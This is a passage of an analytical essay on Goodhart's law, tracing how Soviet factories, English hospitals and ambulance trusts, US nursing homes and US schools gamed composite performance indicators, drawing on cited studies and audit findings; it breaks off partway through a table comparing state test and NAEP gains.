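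Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, calls Soviet production statistics a strong illustration of Goodhart's law. Official figures put annual growth for the whole economy between 1950 and 1987 at 5.2%, while the US Central Intelligence Agency's last estimate was 3.8%. Score inflation doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two series define national income differently. The American series also relied heavily on Soviet data, so it was only partly an independent check.

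Officials could also stop publishing a figure. The official infant mortality rate rose from about 23 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to about 28 in 1974, and Soviet publications then omitted it for roughly a decade. Better registration of deaths in Central Asia probably accounts for part of the rise. A wellbeing index built from published Soviet data would have lost this component just as it was getting worse.

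### The 1965 reform and its reversal

By the early 1960s a factory had many targets besides output, and they often conflicted. Ministries set four for labour alone, covering productivity, the number of employees, the average wage and the total wage bill. In September 1965 the prime minister, Aleksei Kosygin, announced a shorter list. *On Improving Industrial Management* (Kosygin, 1965) set out seven targets for factories: sales, the main types of goods, the wage bill, profit, profitability, payments to the state budget and payments from it. Separate assignments for investment, new technology and supplies remained.

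Sales replaced gross output as the main measure of production. Kosygin reasoned that a factory could count unwanted goods as output but would have trouble selling them. Theory recommends this kind of indicator because it depends on somebody other than the person it judges. It failed because Soviet buyers had no real power to refuse. They needed their suppliers' goodwill to meet their own plans and, according to Kushnirsky, agreed to almost any terms.

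Managers soon learned to raise sales without doing more. They favoured products that used expensive materials and bought-in parts, whose cost counted towards revenue. Power companies pushed as much energy as they could on customers at the end of the year, until planners dropped the sales target for electricity and gas in 1974–75. Price rises also increased sales. The average price of machine tools rose by 42.5% between 1975 and 1980, and that of trucks by 43.7%. Planners routinely assumed lower prices than factories later charged, so factories could beat targets in roubles while missing them in quantities.

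Performance also worsened on the indicators that the reform had dropped. Factories could spend more on materials and even on wages, within the limits of the wage bill, and still earn larger bonuses as long as sales grew. Planners responded to this effort diversion by restoring the target for labour productivity in 1973 and adding one for the share of high-quality products in 1976. Gosplan centrally allotted about 4,000 products before the reform, around 2,700 in 1968–70, and about 4,000 again by 1981. Garvy (1977), in *The Reform Ten Years Later*, describes the result as new rules on top of a system whose basic structure had not changed.

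The closest thing to a controlled comparison in this history comes from the transitional years, when some enterprises had moved to the new system and others still worked under the old rules. Garvy reports that the immediate effect was modest, and even this may overstate the reform's effect because planners tended to move their more profitable factories first. The comparison also measured economic performance, not gaming, so the share of a reported improvement that was real could have changed without anyone noticing.

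Kushnirsky describes a cycle in which planners introduce an indicator as a remedy, its faults emerge, specialists write memos, and another indicator replaces it after a few years. He thought many planners were competent and well aware of the problem, but changed the indicators because they couldn't propose changing the principles of the system.

### A Soviet composite

During the 1970s the bonus fund, the pool from which a factory paid its bonuses, came to depend on a true composite. Berliner summarised the rule, which Kushnirsky quotes, roughly as follows:

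bonus fund = B₀ + W × [k₁(V − V₀) + k₂(P − P₀) + k₃(L − L₀)].

V, P and L are the factory's targets for the year for growth in the value of output, the rate of profit and growth in labour productivity. V₀, P₀ and L₀ are the five-year plan's figures for the same year, and B₀ is the bonus fund that the plan had approved. W is the wage bill from before the five-year plan began, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the weights. A factory could make up for a low productivity target by accepting a higher one for output. In practice the rule varied by industry, and about 30 special bonus funds for particular achievements gave managers still more ways to make up for a penalty.

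Factories had been meeting their targets for total sales while delivering too much of the goods that suited them and too little of the rest. In 1976–77 planners tried to prevent this with a rule that extra deliveries no longer cancelled out missing ones. If a factory with a sales target of 100 million roubles exceeded some contracts by 8 million and fell short on others by 8 million, its actual sales were 100 million, but planners counted only 92 million when they calculated bonuses.

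This rule was sensible, and in 1979 it cut bonus funds by 128 million roubles, but it had little effect on deliveries. The formula relied on contracts, and ministries kept revising plans, prices and delivery terms during the year, so planners struggled to tell which shortfalls were the factory's fault.

Planners tried again with a decree of July 1979, which named two main indicators for bonuses, labour productivity and the share of high-quality products. Kushnirsky counts five that had an effect: net output, the number of employees (because productivity is the ratio of the two), quality, profit and deliveries. He expected factories to offset failure on one with success on another. He also foresaw a new distortion towards labour-intensive goods, because net output includes wages but excludes materials. The planners had already added limits on employment to prevent this. Kushnirsky's prediction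 is hard to check because the decree was, as Hewett wrote in *Soviet Central Planning* (1984), "virtually stillborn".

### Official and effective weights

Hewett blamed the failures mainly on the ministries' incentives rather than on formulas. Each reform gave factories fewer orders or different ones, but Moscow went on judging the ministries by their factories' combined output of major products. A ministry could dismiss a director, control the director's bonus, and grant or withhold favours, so it could still insist on output informally after a reform took it off the official list. Local party secretaries had similar reasons to interfere, since their careers depended on production in their areas, although Hewett knew of no major case in which they had blocked a reform.

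An indicator's official weight is its weight in the formula, and its effective weight is its share of everything that the people judged by the score stand to gain or lose. Suppose a director's bonus depends equally on output, quality, cost and deliveries, so that each has an official weight of 25%. If the director cares three times as much about keeping the ministry's favour as about the bonus, and that favour depends only on output, then the effective weight of output is (0.25 + 3) ÷ 4, or about 81%, and each of the others has about 6%.

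Hewett inferred the ministries' influence from how the system worked, and nobody measured the actual weights. But if they were even roughly this lopsided, adding indicators to the formula could not have achieved much. Going from four equally weighted indicators to ten would lower the effective weight of output only from 81% to 78%. To lower it substantially, Moscow would have had to judge the ministries by something other than output, which none of the reforms did.

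## Did broad scorecards protect patients and nursing home residents?

Health services have used much broader composites than Soviet planners did. England rated its hospitals on about 50 targets and paid its family doctors based on 146 indicators, and the United States rates nursing homes on inspections, staffing and 15 quality measures. Scores rose under all three schemes, and some of the improvement in England was real. But people also gamed the schemes, mostly through the few indicators that decided the result or the figures they reported themselves.

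### Fifty targets and a few that decided the stars

Between 2001 and 2005 the government rated every hospital trust in England from zero to three stars each year. (A trust is a National Health Service unit that runs hospitals, an ambulance service or other care.) Ambulance trusts joined in 2002, and the scheme eventually covered about 600 organisations. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the rating as a summary of a small set of "key targets" and a longer list of indicators in a "balanced scorecard".

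*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes how trusts earned their stars and what happened to those that got none. The health secretary called the 12 hospitals with no stars in 2001 the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs because of the rating. At one zero-star hospital, nurses wanted changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they wore their uniforms.

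The rule for ambulance trusts in 2004–05 shows why the scorecard counted for so little. One key target required trusts to reach 75% of their most urgent (category A) calls within eight minutes. Trusts that reached between 65 and 74% took two penalty points, and those below 65% took six, which meant zero stars however well they did on everything else. Managers also had trouble working out what a better scorecard would earn them, because until the final year the result depended on how other trusts did.

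Response times closely followed these incentives. The table shows the number of trusts that met each of four standards, out of 32 in the first year and 31 after that. The longer limit was 14 minutes for urban trusts and 19 for rural ones.

| Standard | Place in the ratings | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 13 | 22 | 26 |
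| 95% of category A calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Key target | 19 | 24 | 21 | 25 |
| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Scorecard, until 2004 | 13 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Performance on the eight-minute key target improved enormously, while performance on the scorecard standard worsened after 2001–02. The decline looks like the result of diverted effort, although growing demand could also have caused it. Either way, the scorecard had almost no effective weight, which is visible in the results here but not in the Soviet case.

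### Waits fell in England but not in Wales

By March 2003, English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, 10, 16 and 22% of patients on waiting lists, respectively, had waited that long. Funding and goals were broadly similar across the four countries, according to LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a summary of Gwyn Bevan's research. But only England ranked its hospitals in public and punished those at the bottom. Many people in Wales believed hospitals would get extra money if they missed their targets.

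The ambulance services diverged in the same way. England reached the 75% target on average from 2003. The Welsh service missed it, so the Welsh government lowered the target to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005, but the service missed those targets too. Different definitions of an urgent call do not explain the gap, because Welsh auditors reclassified a sample of 471,000 calls by the English rules and found that Wales would have had only 0.6% more category A calls. Lower spending does not explain it either, since the Welsh service spent more per head than rural services in England.

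Bevan was not a neutral observer of the star ratings, since he had been a director at the Commission for Health Improvement, the regulator that helped develop them. But he has documented the gaming more thoroughly than most critics of the ratings. His case is also supported by Scotland's later history, as Scotland caught up with England after it too strengthened accountability for targets.

An experiment in Wisconsin supports the same conclusion. Researchers published reports on the quality of care at one group of hospitals, sent reports privately to the managers of a second group, and gave a third group no report. Hospitals in the public group made significantly greater efforts to improve than the other two groups, even though the reports did not change their share of patients. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that fear for a hospital's reputation drives improvement and that private feedback does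 little.

This is good evidence that stakes change what organisations do. It is weaker evidence about composites, because Wales also had plenty of targets but lacked the consequences. The health services in all four countries also produced their own waiting figures, so it is necessary to look at how English trusts produced theirs.

### What happened to the English figures

Patients were supposed to spend no more than four hours in emergency departments. The share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, even though more people were using the departments. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found evidence that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

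Patient surveys showed longer waits than the official figures. For 2002–03, official figures had 90% of patients getting through within four hours at 139 of the 158 acute hospital trusts, but only 69% of patients in a national survey said they had done so. By 2004–05 the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%. Patients may misjudge how long they wait, and there was no survey from before the target, so the gap of roughly 20 points is not all due to gaming. The survey figure still rose by 8 points in two years, and because hospitals had no control over those answers, the rise is the best evidence that patients actually spent less time waiting.

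Some hospitals had found other ways to meet the target. According to surveys by the British Medical Association, many drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Others made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Those ambulances could not answer other calls, and Bevan and Hood cite a press report that a teenager died because of a two-hour delay. Each organisation had its own star rating, so a hospital could improve its rating in ways that harmed the ambulance service. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for an emergency admission, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

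Ambulance trusts altered their records more directly. If staff record response times honestly, the number of calls should fall fairly smoothly as the times get longer. In about a third of trusts, the Commission for Health Improvement found a break at eight minutes, with a large spike there in the worst cases. To test whether chance could explain a break, the Commission fitted a trend to the calls between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes and used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the suspicious trusts, the actual number fell outside the range that chance would explain.

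The Commission estimated that these "corrections" improved a trust's performance by at most 6%, whereas trusts had gained up to 20% since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin therefore argue that the star ratings produced substantial improvements despite the gaming.

Their argument is persuasive about altered times, but each trust also decided which calls were category A, and the share ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms upgraded the calls they could reach quickly and downgraded the rest, though the Commission found hard evidence of this only once. In 2006, after whistle-blowers came forward, an audit found inaccurate response times at six of 31 trusts. In some cases, staff had changed a call's urgency afterwards to fit the response time. Nobody knows how much of the 20% came from such relabelling.

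Exposure did not always stop gaming, either. Control-room staff at the Wiltshire ambulance service manually changed the response times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, although the Commission had identified it as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier.

Hospital waiting lists were also unreliable. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Three of them had been doing it for about three years or more, so the practice began before the star ratings. The following year the Audit Commission, another public auditor, spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

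In the most harmful case that Bevan and Hood describe, a major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the true number is probably higher. The hospital did not need to falsify any figures, and a star rating could miss this kind of failure completely. Kathy Rowan and colleagues, whom Bevan and Hood cite, found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care.

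Bevan and Hood point out that when an organisation reports that it has met a target, officials at the centre cannot tell which of four things has happened:

1. All the work is going well, including the parts that nobody measures.
2. The measured work is going well at the expense of the rest, as in the eye clinic.
3. The figures look fine, but the way people achieved them defeats the purpose of the target, as when patients waited in ambulances.
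4. The organisation missed the target and hid the fact by manipulating its data, as with the ambulance times.

A broader scorecard can help with the eye clinic by adding a target for follow-up appointments, if that target carries enough weight, but it doesn't stop organisations from manipulating data, so someone has to check the data. Much of the data behind the star ratings came from the organisations being assessed, and nobody audited it systematically. In the studies that Bevan and Hood collected, between 7 and 33% of organisations had gamed a target, but many of these cases were discovered by chance. Their proposed remedies included more auditing and less predictable assessments.

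### Paying family doctors on 146 indicators

The Quality and Outcomes Framework, which began in April 2004, was closer to a weighted sum. Its 146 indicators covered the treatment of chronic diseases such as diabetes, how practices organised their work, and patients' experience. Each indicator carried points, and the total determined roughly a quarter of a practice's income. Failing one indicator did not cancel the points earned on others, so practices had a reason to work on all of them.

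For most of the clinical indicators, the payment rose with the share of suitable patients who had received the right care, up to a ceiling. Doctors could exclude patients who, for example, refused treatment or could not tolerate a drug. This "exception reporting" protects patients from care that is wrong for them, but it is also an easy way to raise a score. Suppose a practice has 100 patients with high blood pressure and has controlled it in 70 of them, for a score of 70%. If it excludes ten of the other 30, its score rises to 78%, although no patient's blood pressure has changed.

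Hugh Gravelle, Matt Sutton and Ada Ma looked for this in Scotland, where practices worked under the same scheme. In their 2010 article, *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract*, they report that practices with more to gain from excluding patients excluded more of them, which suggests that some doctors were gaming. The scale was probably modest. In 2008, Tim Doran and colleagues found that the median English practice excluded 5.3% of patients, and they saw little evidence of widespread gaming.

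Doran and colleagues returned to the scheme in 2011 with *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, which examined what had happened to care the scheme did not pay for. They followed 42 quality indicators at 148 English practices. The scheme paid for 23 of the indicators and not for the other 19. The records began before 2004, so the researchers could project the earlier trends forward and compare them with what happened.

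Care was already improving before the payments began. Improvement sped up on 22 of the 23 paid indicators in the scheme's first year, then levelled off. By 2006–07, 14 of them were still above their earlier trend. The unpaid indicators stayed on trend in the first year but had fallen significantly below it by 2006–07. The shortfall was small, and they were still better than in 2001. This is a mild form of the effort diversion that Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts, and even 146 indicators did not prevent it.

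In 2014 the health service stopped paying for some of the indicators, which let researchers study the effect of removing payments. In *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (2018), Mark Minchin and colleagues compared 12 indicators that had lost their payments with six that had kept them, using the electronic records of 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. Recorded performance fell immediately on all 12 and changed little on the other six.

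The size of the fall depended on how the information got into the record. Recorded lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure fell by 62.3 percentage points. Doctors enter this by hand, and can quickly record advice even if it was brief or never given. Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.1 points, and cholesterol control in patients with heart disease fell by 10.7 points. Laboratories send these results to the record automatically, so the declines suggest that patients actually got less care.

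The fall in recorded advice is harder to interpret. Doctors may have stopped giving it, they may have kept giving it without recording it, or some earlier entries may have reflected little actual advice. Minchin and colleagues thought changes in record-keeping were probably part of the explanation. In any case, the payments led to a lot of box-ticking on the indicator that was easiest to record, and a smaller but more believable improvement where laboratory results provided the evidence.

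### Nursing homes that report on themselves

The US nursing home rating system is a clearer test of whether gaming concentrates in the component with the fewest checks, because it has long combined outside inspections with figures reported by the homes themselves. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older and poorer Americans, created the system after a congressional hearing in 2007. At the hearing, a senator asked why it was easier to shop for washing machines than for a nursing home.

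Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016), in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, studied 1,219 nursing homes in California between 2009 and 2013. In those years a home's rating began with its stars from an on-site inspection. CMS then added a star for a top mark in staffing and another for a top mark in a set of quality measures, and removed a star for each bottom mark. Homes reported both staffing and quality measures themselves. A home that inspectors rated as average, with three stars, could therefore reach five stars through self-reported data, and the study found 125 such cases.

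Homes with five stars overall made an average profit of $16.88 per resident per day, while those with three made $10.44. For a home with 87 residents, the average size in the study, the difference is about $200,000 a year. Some of that gap probably comes from other advantages of five-star homes, such as being in richer neighbourhoods, so it overstates how much a home would gain from two more stars.

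Over the five years, the share of homes with four or five stars for quality measures rose from about 40% to 60%, while inspection stars did not rise. This contrast does not prove that the quality-measure ratings were inflated, because CMS fixes the distribution of inspection stars within each state. It gives five stars to the top 10% of homes and one to the bottom 20%, and recalculates the cut-offs every month, according to CMS's *Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2026). The distribution would therefore have stayed the same even if every home in a state had improved equally.

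Han and colleagues also compared self-reported marks with inspection results, which gave them better evidence than the trend. If homes with good self-reported marks were better, they should have done well in inspections too. But the correlation between the two was only about 0.2 in the same year, and self-reported marks had a slightly negative correlation with the next year's inspection results. Inspections and quality measures may cover different things, so the researchers also examined complaints about the homes in California's state records.

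Complaints were consistent with the inspection ratings. The number of complaints differed significantly between homes that had the same overall rating but different inspection stars. Among homes with the same inspection stars, those that had raised their overall rating by self-reporting generally did no better than those that had not, so the extra stars mostly gave families no information beyond the inspection rating. Homes with four inspection stars were an exception on one of the two tests.

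This check was not fully independent, because the state's records included complaints that CMS had already counted in its ratings. That overlap would tend to make inspection stars look like the better guide. The researchers also counted complaints regardless of severity. Their finding that homes with more to gain were more likely to add stars is even weaker, because they calculated the possible gain from the inspection rating alone, and a home that already had five stars had nothing to gain and could not add any.

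To estimate how many homes were inflating their ratings, the researchers picked out a group that looked honest, with few complaints and no stars added by self-reporting. They used this group to predict the highest plausible rating for every other home, based on its size, ownership and similar characteristics. They counted homes above their predicted maximum as likely inflators. NIHCM (2017), the foundation that funded the research, reports that at least 6% of homes were likely inflators, and that large and for-profit homes were the most likely to inflate. The journal version, *Winning at All Costs* (2018), draws on the same California data. The 6% are only suspected of inflating, because the method would also flag a home that had improved in ways the model did not cover. It would also miss a home that cheated only a little.

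### The rating in 2026

CMS has since closed off some of the easiest ways to inflate a rating. Since 2018 it has taken staffing figures from the Payroll-Based Journal, a system through which homes submit payroll records. CMS's *Staffing Data Submission Payroll Based Journal (PBJ)* describes their use in the star rating. A home that wants to report nurses it doesn't employ now has to falsify its payroll records too. In July 2022 CMS added weekend staffing and staff turnover to the rating. It also stopped adding a star to the overall rating of homes with four stars for staffing, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS enhances 5-star quality measures for nursing homes*. From April 2024, homes whose staffing data are missing or wrong get the lowest score for turnover, according to CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023).

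The quality measures still depend heavily on what homes report about their own residents. One measure is the share of residents on antipsychotic drugs, which some homes have used to keep people with dementia quiet. This measure excludes residents with schizophrenia, because they may need the drugs, so a home can lower its figure by recording a false diagnosis. CMS announced in January 2023 that it would audit these diagnoses and adjust the ratings of homes that had recorded them incorrectly. Since January 2026 it has also used insurance claims to supplement the homes' reports of antipsychotic use, according to *CMS Posts Updates to the Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System*, a notice from AHCA/NCAL, the industry's trade association.

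CMS has also made quality-measure stars harder to earn. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers, describes a 2019 policy under which CMS plans to raise the thresholds for these stars every six months, by half of the average improvement since the last update. The latest increase took effect in July 2026. This keeps five-star ratings scarce, but it treats real and false improvement alike. If the average score rises by 20 points because many homes have stopped reporting some of their bad results, the thresholds rise by ten points. An honest home whose score has not changed then loses its fifth star if it was only five points above the threshold.

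The best recent evidence on false reporting concerns falls. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), compared hospital insurance claims with nursing homes' own reports. The claims show 42,236 falls between July 2022 and June 2023 in which a resident on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, suffered a major injury and went to hospital. The homes had not reported 18,369 of them, or 43%.

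The homes that looked safest left out the largest share of their falls. Homes with published fall rates of 2% or less left out almost two-thirds of the falls in the claims, while homes with rates of 5% or more left out about a third. Some of this is expected, because a home that reports fewer falls gets a lower rate, but families see only the published rate. One large home in New York had 13 falls in the claims and reported three. Its published rate was 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%, and it had five stars overall.

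This fits the prediction that people game the indicator that takes the least effort for its weight. Leaving a box blank takes no effort, and until recently hardly anybody compared the answer with hospital records. Other details in the same data suggest carelessness as well as gaming. Only falls among long-stay residents count towards the stars, yet homes failed to report 27% of those and 54% of falls among short-stay residents. If the stars were the main motive, homes should have left out a larger share of the long-stay falls. However, CMS publishes a rate for many short stays, so those falls can still affect a home's reputation. Five-star homes also failed to report only a slightly larger share of falls than one-star homes, 45% compared with 43%. The inspector general did not investigate why homes left falls out.

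A stronger test would check whether homes began to report quality measures less honestly after payroll records made staffing harder to fake. The inspector general's figures cover a single year, well after that change, so they cannot show whether this happened.

CMS is developing a new measure of falls that will use insurance claims as well as nursing homes' own reports. It accepted HHS OIG's recommendations for improving the data in the meantime, but OIG still lists them as not implemented, with an update due in January 2027. Medicare also plans to base part of its payments to nursing homes on their fall rates, which will give the homes another reason not to report falls.

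## Did broader school accountability formulas reduce score inflation?

American schools have a regular independent test of what their target measures, which hospitals and nursing homes mostly lack. Each state tests nearly all its pupils in certain grades and holds schools accountable for the results. The federal government separately tests a sample of pupils in every state, with no consequences for their schools. State scores have usually risen faster than federal ones, and broad formulas do not seem to have narrowed the gap. The clearest case is Kentucky, which in the 1990s judged its schools on several subjects, written answers, portfolios of classwork and indicators such as attendance.

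### NAEP as an independent check

The federal test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). The government usually gives it every two years, in reading and mathematics, to pupils in grades 4 and 8 (aged about 9 and 13). Around 1,750 pupils in each state take each test. Different pupils get different selections of questions, which makes NAEP hard to drill for.

To compare the two tests, researchers express gains in standard deviations, a measure of how far pupils' scores spread out. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the range to about the 54th percentile. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, bring together several comparisons:

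| Where and when | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York, grade 8 mathematics, 2005–09 | over 0.5 | under 0.1 |
| 26 states, 2003–05 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Four states, mathematics, 1992–2003 (per year) | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Four states, reading, 1992–2003 (per year) | 0.06 | 0.02 |

In the 26 states, only a quarter of the rise in state test scores also appeared on NAEP. The rest may not all be inflation. Teachers may have spent more time on parts of the state curriculum that NAEP hardly covers, so pupils could have learned things NAEP didn't measure. Pupils may also have tried harder on the state test than before.

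Daniel Koretz, a testing researcher, developed much of the theory of score inflation. A test samples a subject much as a poll samples voters, and the score is a fair guide to the whole subject only while teachers can't predict the sample. Once they can, they may give more time to the parts that come up and less to the rest. Koretz calls this reallocation, and it is a form of effort diversion within a single subject. Teachers may also teach tricks, such as crossing out obviously wrong multiple-choice answers, which he calls coaching.

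### Cheating, triage and exclusion

Some teachers changed their pupils' answer sheets. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched Chicago's results for classrooms where scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where many pupils had the same unlikely runs of answers. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. Cheating also became more common after fairly small increases in the stakes. The estimate is a minimum because the method is designed to detect altered answer sheets and may miss other cheating, such as whispering hints.

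The city then retested some of the classrooms under close supervision. The classrooms the method had flagged lost much of their earlier gain, while those with large gains but normal answer patterns kept theirs. This is good evidence that the method found real cheating.

Cheating on this scale would not explain a gap that widens every year. If teachers in 5% of classrooms inflated their pupils' scores by one standard deviation every year, the city's average would always be 0.05 standard deviations too high, but its measured growth would be correct. This is Nove's law of equal cheating, which assumes that the amount of cheating stays constant. Cheating in Chicago grew with the stakes, so that assumption is no safer there than it was in Soviet factories.

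In Atlanta, principals and administrators took part in the cheating as well. State investigators reported in 2011 that they had found cheating at 44 schools, and a court later convicted 11 educators of racketeering. According to *Under pressure in Atlanta*, an article on special education in the district, the scandal was the largest of its kind in the country. A check run by the district would have been of little use, since some of the people responsible for it had the same reasons as the teachers to want high scores.

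One response that broke no rules was to focus on pupils near the pass mark, since many accountability systems counted only the share of pupils above it. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) compared Chicago pupils who took the tests after new accountability rules were introduced in 1996 and 2002 with earlier pupils who had similar starting scores. Pupils in the middle of the range gained noticeably in reading and mathematics, but the weakest did not, and the evidence on the strongest was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach concluded that the position of the pass mark determines which pupils get teachers' time.

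That conclusion fits the incentives well, but it may not hold everywhere. Ho and Polikoff also cite research that looked for the same pattern in test scores and did not find it. The Chicago gains were on the tests used for accountability, so they are better evidence of where teachers directed their effort than of how much students learned.

Florida's schools could also change who took the test, because pupils in some special education categories were exempt. Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, followed individual pupils in six large counties before and after the state introduced a new test in 1996. Schools became significantly more likely to reclassify pupils as disabled if the pupils came from poor families or had previously scored badly. Most of this increase happened in low-income schools close to failing the state's standard. Schools taking in more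 pupils with disabilities is unlikely to explain the increase, because the study followed the same pupils over time.

Adding more subjects to the formula would do little to stop schools from exempting weak pupils, because exempting a pupil who is weak in every subject raises all the averages.

### Kentucky's broad index

Kentucky replaced its entire school system in 1990, after its supreme court ordered reform. The central part of the new system was the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), which assessed students through essays, physical tasks and collected classwork, according to Education Week (1995). The state combined each school's results across subjects with non-test indicators, such as attendance and dropout rates, into a single index. Teachers at schools that improved enough could receive a share of millions of dollars in statewide bonuses, while schools that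 fell short faced outside intervention, as Education Week (1998) reported.

On paper, this design dealt with several kinds of gaming. A pupil writing an essay has no wrong answers to cross out. Work at the four levels (novice, apprentice, proficient and distinguished) earned 0, 40, 100 and 140 points, so a school gained by moving its weakest pupils up from novice as well as by getting others past the proficient mark. Schools also had little chance to exclude pupils as Florida's did. Koretz (1997), in *The Assessment of Students With Disabilities in Kentucky*, found that nearly all pupils with disabilities took the regular tests, except those with the most serious ones. (Many of those in fourth grade scored zero in mathematics or did not try the questions.)

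Scores rose in every subject at every level of school. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reports that the largest gains in the 1997 results were in reading and mathematics. NAEP tests both subjects, so researchers could check those gains against NAEP results.

Koretz and Barron (1998), in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, compared gains on Kentucky's state test, KIRIS, with gains on NAEP and found severe inflation. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS and did not rise at all on NAEP. In mathematics, gains on NAEP between 1992 and 1996 were about a quarter as large as those on KIRIS. The ratio was also about a quarter in the 26 states a decade later, most of which used much narrower measures.

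Differences in content between Kentucky's tests and NAEP are a less convincing explanation here than elsewhere, because Kentucky drew on NAEP's frameworks when it designed its tests. Teachers' accounts also point to inflation. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a RAND survey in which teachers attributed their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. Their answers are more credible because they had good reason to claim the opposite.

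Familiarity with the test probably explains why covering many subjects did so little to limit score inflation. KIRIS was new and unusual, and pupils who learned to set out written answers the way its markers wanted could use that skill in reading, mathematics and science. In the earlier model, this is a single trick that raises many indicators.

Some real improvement came later. Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998 on NAEP, a test with no stakes for schools. Scores on such a test can still rise because different pupils take it, and at first it was unclear whether the state had simply left more pupils with disabilities out of the sample. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state's reading test and concluded that the gain was as large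 as first reported.

It is harder to tell whether portfolio scores were inflated. The portfolios collected pieces that pupils had written and revised over months, so they covered skills that a timed test cannot. But pupils' own teachers marked the writing portfolios, and their school's rewards depended partly on those marks, so portfolios may well have been the easiest component to game. The NAEP comparison cannot show whether they were, because it covers only reading and mathematics. Portfolios were also hard to mark consistently. Ho and Polikoff cite work by Koretz and colleagues on a similar scheme in Vermont, where it was difficult to make portfolios affordable, precise and useful in the classroom at the same time.

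Lawrence Picus estimated that the whole KIRIS testing system cost between $120 million and $254 million in the 1995–96 school year, according to a Hoover Institution account of the reform. A review panel concluded in 1995 that the state was attempting too much, too fast.

Kentucky's record shows that a broad composite can be badly inflated even when its designers avoid multiple-choice questions and count nearly all students. But Kentucky is a single state with a new test and large rewards, so this case cannot establish how inflated a narrower index with the same rewards would have been.

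### From No Child Left Behind to five indicators

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 (NCLB) made school accountability national. Schools had to meet rising targets for the share of pupils who were proficient in reading and mathematics, with the aim of reaching 100% by 2014. These targets applied to the whole school and to each large enough group of pupils, such as those from poor families or those with disabilities. Schools also had to test 95% of each group, which limited their ability to exclude pupils, and meet a target on one further indicator, usually attendance or graduation. A school that missed any of these requirements failed for the year.

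A school with five such groups therefore faced ten proficiency targets on top of the two for the whole school. But all 12 were based on the same two tests, so drilling for those tests could help with all of them.

States found ways to soften the rules. Under a provision called Safe Harbor, a school could meet a target by cutting the share of pupils below proficient by a tenth. A school with 50 proficient pupils out of 100 could therefore satisfy a 75% target by raising five more to proficiency, and California's allowance for statistical error reduced that to two. One analysis found that Kentucky's choices, including a minimum group size of 60, cut the number of failing schools by 75% compared with stricter rules. A high minimum can be defended because small groups produce erratic results, but states also had an interest in reporting fewer failures, and changing the definition was easier than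 improving the schools.

From 2011 the federal government let states use broader measures in exchange for other commitments, and in 2015 Congress replaced NCLB with the Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA). State formulas now have to include:

- achievement on tests;
- a second academic measure, often pupils' growth;
- high-school graduation rates;
- the progress of pupils who are learning English;
- a measure of school quality or success, for which most states chose chronic absence.

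ESSA also lowered the stakes. States have to single out only the lowest-performing 5% of schools that receive federal money for poor pupils, high schools that graduate fewer than 67% of pupils, and schools where particular groups of pupils do badly. The sanctions are milder too. The theory therefore suggests less inflation under ESSA, because schools are judged on more indicators and gain less from gaming them.

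The gap between state tests and NAEP has not shrunk as this would suggest. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, May 2026) compares gains on the two, using only states whose tests stayed the same from one round of NAEP to the next. The gains below are in standard deviations over two years, and small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Period | Federal rules | State tests | NAEP | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
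| 2009–11 | NCLB | 0.094 | 0.038 | 0.056 |
| 2011–13 | NCLB, with the first waivers | 0.043 | 0.045 | −0.001 |
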